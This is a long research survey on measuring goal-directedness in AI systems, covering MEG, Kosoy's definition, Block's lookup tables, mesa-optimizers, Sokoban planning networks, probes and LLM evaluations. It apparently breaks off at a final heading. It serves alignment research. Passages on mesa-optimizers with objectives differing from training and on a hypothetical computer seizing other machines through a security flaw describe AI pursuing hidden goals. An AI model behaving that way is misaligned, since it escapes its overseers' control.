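Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy looks like the result of optimising some reward function. They imagine generating policies in three ways. The first draws a policy at random. The second draws a reward function at random and picks a near-optimal policy for it. The third does the same with a sparse reward function, which is close to zero almost everywhere, so doing well requires planning further ahead. They measure a policy's goal-directedness by dividing its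 probability under one of the reward-based methods by its probability under a less goal-directed method.

The world of L and R has four deterministic policies: always go to L, always go to R, always stay and always switch. A random draw selects each with probability 1/4. If ending a step in L gives one random reward and ending it in R gives another, the optimal policy is to go to the state with the higher reward, so going to L and going to R each have a probability of 1/2. These two policies have a goal-directedness of 2, and the other two have a goal-directedness of 0. This result depends on attaching rewards to states. If each of the four transitions had its own random reward, always switching would sometimes be optimal, and its goal-directedness would be above 0.

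Counting policies in this way is impractical in large worlds, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which of the two methods generated a policy. If the methods are equally likely beforehand and the classifier gives the reward-based method a probability p, the ratio is p / (1 − p). They tested this on 10,000 random worlds, each with 10 states and 4 actions. The most informative feature was whether the policy stayed put in a state, followed by how many other states it could reach. Optimal policies tended to stay put less and keep more states within reach.

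They then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, computing the training loss on either every token or one random token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of model by their internal activations. It also generalised to models trained on a different set of problems, giving one-token models the highest scores, ten-token models lower scores and all-token models the lowest. But the number of tokens in the loss is only a distant proxy for the sparsity of a reward, and the experiment does not show that the one-token models pursue goals more than the others do.

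Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a classifier can find goals inside a network, since many different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from the networks' raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a network's weights determine what it does, and running the network on examples would probably reveal its task. The information was in the weights, but in a form the classifiers could not use. The test also differs from Xu and Rivera's, which used activations instead of raw weights and tried to detect a style of training instead of a particular goal.

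### Goals that are shorter than the behaviour they explain

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy takes a different approach in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (2023). Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Kosoy measures complexity by the length of the shortest program. But where they compared the lengths of whole descriptions, Kosoy compares the length of a goal with the length of a program good enough to achieve it. The score of a deterministic policy π is

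g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, U is a utility function, and M determines the agent's prior beliefs. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π according to U and those beliefs. A policy scores highly if its goal and beliefs are short to state but every policy that does at least as well by them requires a long program.

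Suppose a goal and beliefs take 1,000 bits to state, and the shortest program that does as well as π takes 5,000. The score is then at least 4,000. Now consider the trivial utility function that rewards exactly π's moves. If π takes 6,000 bits, this utility function takes about 6,000 too. The shortest program that does as well as π takes at most 6,000 bits, because π is itself such a program, so this utility function contributes a score of about zero. The definition therefore excludes the trivial goal without restricting which variables a goal may mention.

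A commenter on Kosoy's post pointed out that some very capable programs may also score low. A program that searches every possible game of chess plays perfectly if it has unlimited time, but it is short because it needs only the rules, the goal and a search routine. For the goal of winning, even the best chess program could therefore score little more than the length of a search routine. Kosoy agreed that the point was important, called the definition a toy model, and expected a realistic version to count computing time as well as length.

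Kosoy also hoped that a sufficiently goal-directed policy would have an essentially unique goal, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann. The proposed conjecture was that, for ideal agents with known prior beliefs, any two utility functions with the same ideal policy must agree, up to scale and a constant, in the neighbourhood of every possible history. Another comment led Kosoy to accept that this is false, because setting a utility function to zero after some action that the agent never takes leaves the same policy optimal. Kosoy thinks that a weaker version may be true, but has not proved one. The counterexample concerns only histories that the agent avoids, but those histories matter if someone later blocks its preferred action.

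### Variables and circumstances

An observer using MEG must choose which variables a goal may concern, and the score depends heavily on this choice, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for cheese and 0.69 for going left. If utility can depend on a program's inputs and actions in any way, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. This is the trivial goal again, and MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. They avoid the problem by choosing variables that exclude the program's actions, such as the states of the grid.

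Leaving out the variable the agent cares about can make the score misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend treating a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. The score also depends on the level of detail, because the highest possible score for a single decision is the natural logarithm of the number of actions. A mouse with two possible moves can score at most 0.69, and one with four can score up to 1.39. A chess program may score higher than a mouse merely because it makes more decisions with more options.

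The score also covers only the situations that the policy encounters. Suppose two programs differ only in their first move, which takes one to a room with cheese and the other to an empty room. They would behave identically if placed in the same room, but only the first program reaches a room where its behaviour can give much evidence of a goal. In the CoinRun training levels, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end would have scored about equally well. An observer would have to move the coin and measure the score again to distinguish these goals, an extension that MacDermott and colleagues leave to future work.

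Computing the score also requires running other policies in the program's environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. In large environments the calculation may be too slow to be practical.

### Can a measure of goal-directedness be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such choices make objective measurement impossible. Some of their examples cause little trouble for MEG. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it moves, random movement reaches the black hole as well as any other policy. MEG scores every policy zero for this goal because the goal predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance does. The same is true of the goal of reaching cheese when the grid contains none.

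The point about granularity is harder to answer. The problem is to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. In the original grid, the mouse that approaches the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 both for wanting any cheese and for wanting only this piece. Suppose an experimenter replaces the cheese with another piece in half of the runs, and the mouse approaches the new piece just as often. The goal of getting any cheese still scores 0.19, but the score for getting the original piece falls to about 0.10, because that goal doesn't help predict what the mouse does in the runs with the new piece.

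The measure can therefore distinguish a more detailed goal from a less detailed one if the observer includes a situation in which they predict different behaviour. But an observer could always add another condition, such as that the mouse wants cheese only until next Tuesday, and no experiment can test them all. When the data include no situation that distinguishes two goals, the goals score equally, and an observer who reports only one is making a choice that the data don't settle.

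Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice shows that a score can also depend on what the model leaves out. Suppose a mouse approaches the cheese 80% of the time when it is alone, but walks away 80% of the time when a rival is watching, and the two situations are equally common. In a model that ignores the rival, the mouse approaches the cheese half the time and gets a score of 0 for wanting cheese. Now suppose that walking away lures the rival off and lets the mouse return for the cheese, while approaching at once starts a fight in which it loses the cheese. In a model that includes these effects, the same behaviour gets a score of 0.19.

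In this example, the observer knows how the rival will respond and can treat it as part of the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard are more concerned with cases in which each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The observer then needs game theory and further assumptions about what each mouse knows, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical objection to using MEG on AI systems that interact with people and with one another, but a score that is hard to compute may still have a correct value.

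*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that Rajcic and Søgaard's argument does not defeat MEG, which is openly relative to a model, because MEG makes the interpretation explicit and states the score relative to candidate goals. This seems right. As with the diagrams of Kenton and colleagues, observers who make the same modelling choices will get the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. But their argument does succeed against anyone who quotes a score as a property of the system alone.

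Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how AI systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, instead of assigning goals to the systems. This could reveal harmful behaviour that a single-agent model would miss. But an observer who looks for signs such as persistence still has to decide what counts as persisting. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that simulations may become outdated as people use the systems in new ways.

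A relative measure still needs a way to choose the model. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power, but on its own this leads back to the trivial goal, because no variables predict a deterministic program better than its own inputs and actions. The observer has to add a restriction, such as excluding actions or penalising complicated utility functions, and then has to choose the size of any penalty. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's performance on an assigned task with what its capabilities would allow, instead of measuring how well a goal fits its behaviour.

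## Whether a program's internal workings single out a goal

Measures of goal-directedness compare goals by the actions they predict, so they cannot distinguish between goals that predict the same actions. Examining the program's internal workings can sometimes distinguish between them.

Suppose two programs act in the world of L and R. Each stores a table of rewards, works out where its actions lead and picks the best plan. The first stores the original reward, which favours being in R, and the second stores the shaped reward, which favours only arriving there. At a discount factor of 0.5 they have the same policy. If an engineer changes the stored discount factor to 0.9, the first program stays in R and the second leaves for L, as anyone who could read the code would have predicted.

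Suppose someone records what either planner does after every possible history when its discount factor is 0.5, and writes a third program that looks up its moves in this record. The third program behaves exactly like the two planners at that setting, but nothing inside it singles out either reward, and it has no discount factor to change.

### Tables that copy planners

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses a table of this kind to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. In Block's example, programmers list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with what the two sides have typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It replies sensibly to anything, but Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the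 programmers thought of every reply.

Block's other example is closer to the question of goals. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. On either board alone, his moves fit the goal of winning. But his method guarantees that if he wins one game he loses the other, which nobody would predict from the goal of winning both.

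An observer who watches both boards can detect Jones's method from his behaviour. Behaviour can't distinguish a complete table from the planner, however, because the two make the same move in every situation. The planner's goal therefore predicts the table's moves just as well as the planner's. Someone who thinks goals are inner causes of behaviour can reply that the goal belongs to whoever compiled the table, much as Kenton and colleagues attribute a thermostat's agency to its designers.

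Such tables are far too large to build. Block considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, with 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. But size matters to an observer with a real program, because a program that responds well to far more histories than it has room to list must compute its responses in some more compact way. Whether that computation has to involve planning is an open question.

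### Must compact, successful programs plan?

In an influential 2019 definition, Evan Hubinger and colleagues called a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Both planners in the world of L and R meet this definition, unlike the table. Hubinger and colleagues called an optimiser that arises through training a "mesa-optimizer", and warned that its objective might differ from the one used to train it.

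In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) asked for a proof or a disproof that a system very probably contains a world model and a search process if it robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of possible states. The word "robustly" excludes cases such as a computer that waits a day and then takes over other machines through a security flaw. Such a computer may look like it is scheming, but it fails as soon as someone patches the flaw.

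In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) describes agent structure as a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. He suggests excluding lookup tables by limiting the program's length. With two possible inputs per step, a table for 100 steps needs about 10³⁰ rows, so a short program that does as well must exploit some regularity. The tasks also have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a program could solve every one by following the left-hand wall, without planning.

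Altair wants a function that takes a program's length, running time and shortfall from ideal performance, and returns the least agent structure the program could have. He wrote in 2024 that this idea was not yet even a conjecture, because "agent structure" and most of the other terms were undefined.

A program may plan without having separate parts for planning and modelling. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint described a program that keeps only a current plan and improves it step by step using sampled world models, without storing a best model. Flint argued that it would arrive at the same plan as a program with a separate world model, though generally with more computation. If so, any proof that the parts must be separate would probably have to assume that the program is efficient.

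A proof would still not identify the goal. *Behavior versus structure* says that structure is of interest because agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not generalise, whereas agent-like structure implies that it will. But in the new levels, the CoinRun agents still avoided obstacles skilfully and ran past the coin. An observer who knew that a program plans would expect it to be competent in new situations, but would not know what goal that competence would serve.

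### A world model recovered from a policy

For the world model alone, there is a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the policy of a sufficiently general agent contains enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. Their agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state or taking an action there, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that:

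- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current one in full;
- the transition probabilities never change, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other;
- the agent has at least two actions and never randomises;
- for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The reconstruction works by offering the agent choices. Suppose an observer does not know that the mouse on ice ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.75. The observer asks the mouse to return to the middle and choose right ten times. The mouse can succeed either by ending up on the right at most r times or by ending up there more than r times, and its actions show which it is attempting. With r = 7, the better choice is "more than 7", which has a probability of 0.53. With r = 8, it is "at most 8", with a probability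 of 0.76. If the mouse switches between these two values of r, its chance of ending up on the chosen side is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the range narrows to between 0.744 and 0.754.

A less than perfect agent may switch too early or too late, which blurs the estimate. If P is the true probability of a transition, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

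√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.75, this gives the following limits.

| Depth of goals | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must therefore have an accurate world model if its goals are deep enough. Rare transitions are an exception, since an error of 0.02 is 20 times the probability of an event that has a 0.001 chance of happening. The theorem also doesn't show that agents have a world model if they are good only at goals for the next step. Such an agent need only know which action is most likely to work, and many different sets of probabilities would make the same action the best choice.

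The last assumption is demanding and may be stronger than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The theorem determines a world model but not a goal, because the observer supplies the goal. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and a goal, so the observer still needs two of the three to find the third. If the mouse took "end up on the right" to mean "end up on the left", the observer would infer a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.75.

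The theorem also does not distinguish a lookup table from a planner. The reconstruction uses only the policy, so a table that copies a general agent's policy yields the same world model as the agent. Richens and colleagues note that they prove the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Finding out how a program uses the information it contains requires examining its internal workings.

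### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each stands on a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error. The network had no built-in search procedure or model of how boxes move. It does three rounds of internal computation before each move.

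Their first evidence came from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Decoding the routes round by round suggested that they grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and that the network abandoned routes that turned out to be blocked. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers held the player still for five steps.

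A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the network's activations to see whether its behavior changed. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short route. They then added the patterns their probes had learned, so that the activations represented the long route instead. When they did this in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random patterns of similar size. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

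Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of the same design and found its plans without probes. Each of the network's channels holds one number per square, and many channels stand for a direction of movement. A high number in one of these means that a box or the player will leave that square in that direction. The researchers labelled the channels by inspecting them and checking how well they predicted later moves, then tested the labels by intervention. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that carry paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Editing the movement channels made the network take a different action, chosen by the researchers, 88.1% of the time. Edits based on probes succeeded 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the player, which the researchers attribute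 to the probes also relying on merely correlated channels.

They then traced the planning to the network's weights. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, while obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level.

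These findings also help identify the network's goal, which is better described as getting the boxes onto the targets than as getting them there quickly. Both descriptions fit ordinary play, and the second seems natural because the training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no penalty for length in the numbers the network uses to compare paths. Its planner usually picks the shorter path because a shorter path connects to its target first, and they used this fact to make the network take the longer of two paths.

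Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. That seems fair, although its objective is hard to isolate because the same numbers represent both a path and how good it is. The evidence also doesn't show whether the network's goal is about targets or the pixels that mark them, since the two always occur together in training. Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point about a mouse that learns to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. The mouse's internal state alone does not determine whether it is after cheese or something yellow.

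### Reading internal states as beliefs and desires

In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a more ambitious programme, which he called propositional interpretability. It aims to explain an AI system in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that a door is locked or wanting it to be open. Ideally, researchers would have a running log of everything a system believes and wants.

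Researchers usually look for a goal in a program's internal workings by finding an internal state and checking whether it does what a belief, desire or intention typically does. Friedman and Duede (2026) object to this method in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. A belief should usually be true, fit with other beliefs, occur across many subjects and guide behaviour. A desire should dispose the system to act in ways that would fulfil the desire if the system's beliefs were true. Part of each test is therefore about behaviour.

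Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes are precise enough to distinguish belief from acceptance. A person can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as an engineer may when assuming the heaviest possible load. Acceptance changes with the stakes, while belief should change only with the evidence, so an observer has to vary each separately and watch what the system does to tell them apart. A probe trained to detect truth in a language model may miss this distinction, and may not be detecting truth at all. One early probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, though later work has overcome many of these problems.

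Other philosophers are more optimistic. Friedman and Duede quote Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who argue that behavioural evidence about language models is limited but that "we have perfect internal access" to them. However, we can read every number inside a model without knowing what the numbers mean. Even in Sokoban, Bush and colleagues could label a square for their probes only after seeing what the player later did there.

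The objection shows that internal evidence cannot replace behavioural evidence, but internal evidence is still useful. Once behaviour in some situations has fixed what an internal state stands for, the state can help predict behaviour in untested situations, as it did when Taufeeque and colleagues steered their network onto the longer path. How much this narrows the candidate goals depends on how the program is built.

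Of the two mice at the doors, one has beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 and equal stakes, and the other has even beliefs and unequal stakes. Suppose a program that behaves like them stores two numbers for each door and multiplies them to choose. If a new smell changes the first number as Bayes' rule requires and never affects the second, an observer has good reason to read the first as a probability and the second as a value, and can see which mouse the program resembles. If the program stores only the products, 0.8 for the left door and 0.2 for the right, both descriptions still fit, and nothing else inside the program could show which is right.

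## Testing whether language models pursue the goals they are given

It is hard to infer a program's goal from its behaviour or internal workings, so some researchers instead give a language model a goal in its prompt and measure how far it pursues that goal. They still don't know the model's competence or beliefs, and low competence or mistaken beliefs can make a model that pursues the goal look like one that ignores it.

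### Unwilling or unable

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities and resources to achieve a given goal. Their formula compares three levels of expected performance:

GD = (actual − random) / (best possible with the agent's capabilities − random)

An agent that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly. One that does only as well as random choice scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. A score above 1 means the researchers have misjudged the agent's capabilities.

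The 0.8 mouse has an expected utility of 0.6, and a mouse that moves at random has 0. If the 0.8 mouse can see perfectly, it could have reached 1, so its goal-directedness is 0.6. If its eyes mislead it one time in five, it could not have done better than 0.6, so its goal-directedness is 1. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is 0.19 in both cases. The new score therefore depends on how well the mouse could have done, which its choices in this grid don't reveal.

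Everitt and colleagues estimate this by giving the model parts of the task separately. They use a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers explain in the prompt that repeated measurements give a better estimate.

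In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Suppose there are three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The best tower is then 18 cm, and two random blocks average 16 cm. To estimate the model's capability, the researchers ask it in separate runs to work out the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate the tower task by adding a randomly chosen error to each true height and picking the two blocks that seem tallest. If the errors are +1.2, −0.9 and 0 cm, the blocks seem to be 7.2, 7.1 and 10 cm high, so the simulated model leaves out the 8 cm block and builds a 16 cm tower.

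The researchers average 10,000 such simulations. If the average is 17.8 cm and the real model's towers average 17.2 cm, the model's goal-directedness is (17.2 − 16) / (17.8 − 16) = 0.67.

They used the same method for three harder tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Capabilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower without knowing the heights | Estimating heights |
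| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Thinking of divisions, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Also build the two towers, with a 20% chance that an action turns into a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting Wikipedia excerpt | The same, plus building a stated pair of towers |
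| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

### Measuring a block only once

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, though they seemed to fall slightly short in the two tasks with unknown heights, where the gap was too small to be certain. According to the forum post *GDM paper*, these two models scored over 95% and GPT-4 over 70%, so the test was already mostly saturated. The developers have since released successors to all eight models, but this test would probably not show whether the successors are more goal-directed.

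Much of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Models took fewer measurements per block when measuring the heights was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o lost points when they also had to choose which towers to build. They did no better than other models on that task, although they were almost perfect at building a stated pair.

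A long prompt can make a model perform worse, which might have explained the results. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on two other measures based on the idea of persistence in human psychology. The first was whether a model rebuilt a 15-block tower after it fell, though the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. The second was how many measurements a model took when its only task was to estimate a height, where Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception. The number of measurements is a doubtful sign of persistence, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output.

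Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" slightly improved its towers in the information-gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below the level predicted from its separate height estimates, although it was one of the two highest-scoring models.

A model can score low and still be pursuing a goal, because the score measures only pursuit of the stated goal. Developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once could be pursuing a fairly tall tower in few steps. Everitt and colleagues accept this, and compare such a model to a person who weighs a task against the effort it takes. The score also depends on the model doing its best in the small tasks. If it measures carelessly there too, the researchers will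 underestimate its capability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

### A language model in a maze

A model can also use all its skill and still fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this kind of failure from a lack of goal-directedness. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model with public weights, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid and chose one move at a time.

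The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open rooms to mazes with only one route between any two squares. Each combination of five sizes and six wall densities had ten random grids, and the model attempted each grid ten times. An algorithm calculated the best moves for comparison.

The model chose an optimal move every time in open grids, but only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. Its accuracy also fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest. These results fit a model that pursues the goal square with limited skill, since one that ignored the goal would do badly in open grids too.

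The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes a maze harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. This is evidence against a preference for particular layouts, but averaging could hide one. If the original grids had goals on the left and right equally often, a model that favoured moving right would do better on some reflected grids and worse on others, and its average score might not change. The perfect score in open rooms is better evidence against a strong preference of this kind.

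Adding a key to the grid affected the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

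Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games. Their prompt may have added to the effect, because it explained at length how to use keys and doors. The 17% alone does not show whether the model has a weak second goal of collecting keys or pursues only the goal square and makes a particular kind of mistake. Lengthening the detour to the key might help distinguish these, since a weak second goal should affect the model's behavior less as the detour gets longer.

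### Judging moves by the model's own map

To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe on its activations. The probe receives the activations from just before the model starts to reason, along with the coordinates of a square. It predicts whether that square is open, a wall, the goal or the model's position.

The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. A linear probe identified at most 39%, so the activations do not seem to encode the map linearly. The maps decoded by the first probe were also blurred. It usually labelled the goal square correctly, but it gave several neighbouring squares the same label. Arghal and colleagues report that its best guesses for the goal and the model's position were each exactly right about 80% of the time in the smallest grids and at most 40% of the time in the largest. Even in the largest grids, the guesses were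 less than two squares off on average.

The researchers then calculated the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on this map. Suppose the goal is to the right of the model, but the decoded map places it above, and the model moves up. This looks like a failure to pursue the goal to an observer who knows only the real grid, but one who also has the decoded map can explain it as a sensible attempt to reach the goal from a false belief. The model would then resemble the mouse that chooses perfectly but is wrong about the side one time in five.

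If this explanation is right, behavioural scores underestimate how far the model pursues its goal. It would also be a mistake to infer a different goal from its wrong moves, or to try to correct those moves by changing its goal when a better map would be enough.

But some of that 57.9% would be expected by chance. Usually one or two of the four moves are optimal, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make many of the wrong moves look optimal. The figure is also an average over grid sizes, and it varied with wall density, from 88.4% in grids with few walls to 37.4% in the densest mazes, where the model made mistakes most often.

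The decoded map also predicts the model's moves worse than the real grid does. Averaged over the five sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal in the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was usually right in the real grid (86.6% of the time in the smallest grids and 61.1% in the largest). Some errors in the map must therefore come from the probe rather than the model. The researchers got better results when they considered several possible positions of the goal and the model and counted a move as optimal if it suited any of them. However, this makes it easier for any move to count as optimal, especially with ten candidate positions.

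A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the model's move changes. The researchers took activations from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else, and copied them into a run on the original grid. Copying them into one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. The move changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text, such as the description of the grid. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it another grid, so this result does not show that the model uses the map the probe decoded. In Sokoban, by contrast, adding a decoded route to one layer usually made the network follow it. The researchers' forum post, *A behavioural and representational evaluation of goal-directedness*, calls their results "largely correlational".

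They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The best version got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5% after. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But routes often continue in the same direction, so a decoder that repeated one move would also beat random guessing. The activations contain some information about future moves, but this is weaker evidence of a plan than the Sokoban experiments.

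### Systematic and random failures

Another way to study failures is to repeat a task and see whether the model fails the same way each time. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should keep producing the same kind of wrong outcome. If its failures vary at random, no single goal predicts them.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is how much its answers differ between attempts. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

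error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

In the mouse example, a move towards the cheese can be written as (1, 0) and a move away as (0, 1), with error measured as the squared distance from (1, 0). The mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time has an average move of (0.8, 0.2), so its squared bias is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. It moves away the other 20% of the time, with an error of 2 each time, so its average error is 0.4. The remaining 0.32 is variance.

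| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With only two options, error-incoherence is the chance that a second attempt would succeed after a typical mistake. The best mouse in the table therefore has the highest error-incoherence, even though it pursues cheese most reliably. The researchers mainly used a version of this measure based on log-probabilities, but found similar results with squared distances.

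One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question or task. On every kind of task, the models' errors varied more when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Newer models have since overtaken all of those tested.

Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation based on the arguments rather than the models, which is that a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can support more. Telling models to reason for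 longer slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign of an unstable answer rather than the cause of the instability.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, the consistent part of their error (bias) shrank faster than the random part (variance). They concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

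RobertM's forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this conclusion relies on an unusual meaning of "incoherent". Even an extremely capable model with tiny errors would count as highly incoherent if those errors were mostly random. RobertM also points out that bias can come from inability. The smallest imitation models got stuck because they could not follow the algorithm, not because they were pursuing a different goal.

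*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* records the replies, in which one of the paper's researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another defended the finding about length as extremely robust and argued that random departures from the intended goal are still safer than consistent ones. That argument seems right about the departures, but the measure doesn't show how consistently a model pursues the goal when it succeeds. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that bias could dominate if developers train models on a badly chosen objective, though they believe this was not a significant problem in their tasks.

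If a model fails at random, a different goal is a less likely explanation for its failures. The model may be pursuing the goal in the prompt but failing because its skill is limited. Systematic failures do not prove that a model has the wrong goal, however. A model that always misreads the same wall in a maze will make the same wrong move every time, even though it is trying to reach the right square.

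### Consistency over longer tasks

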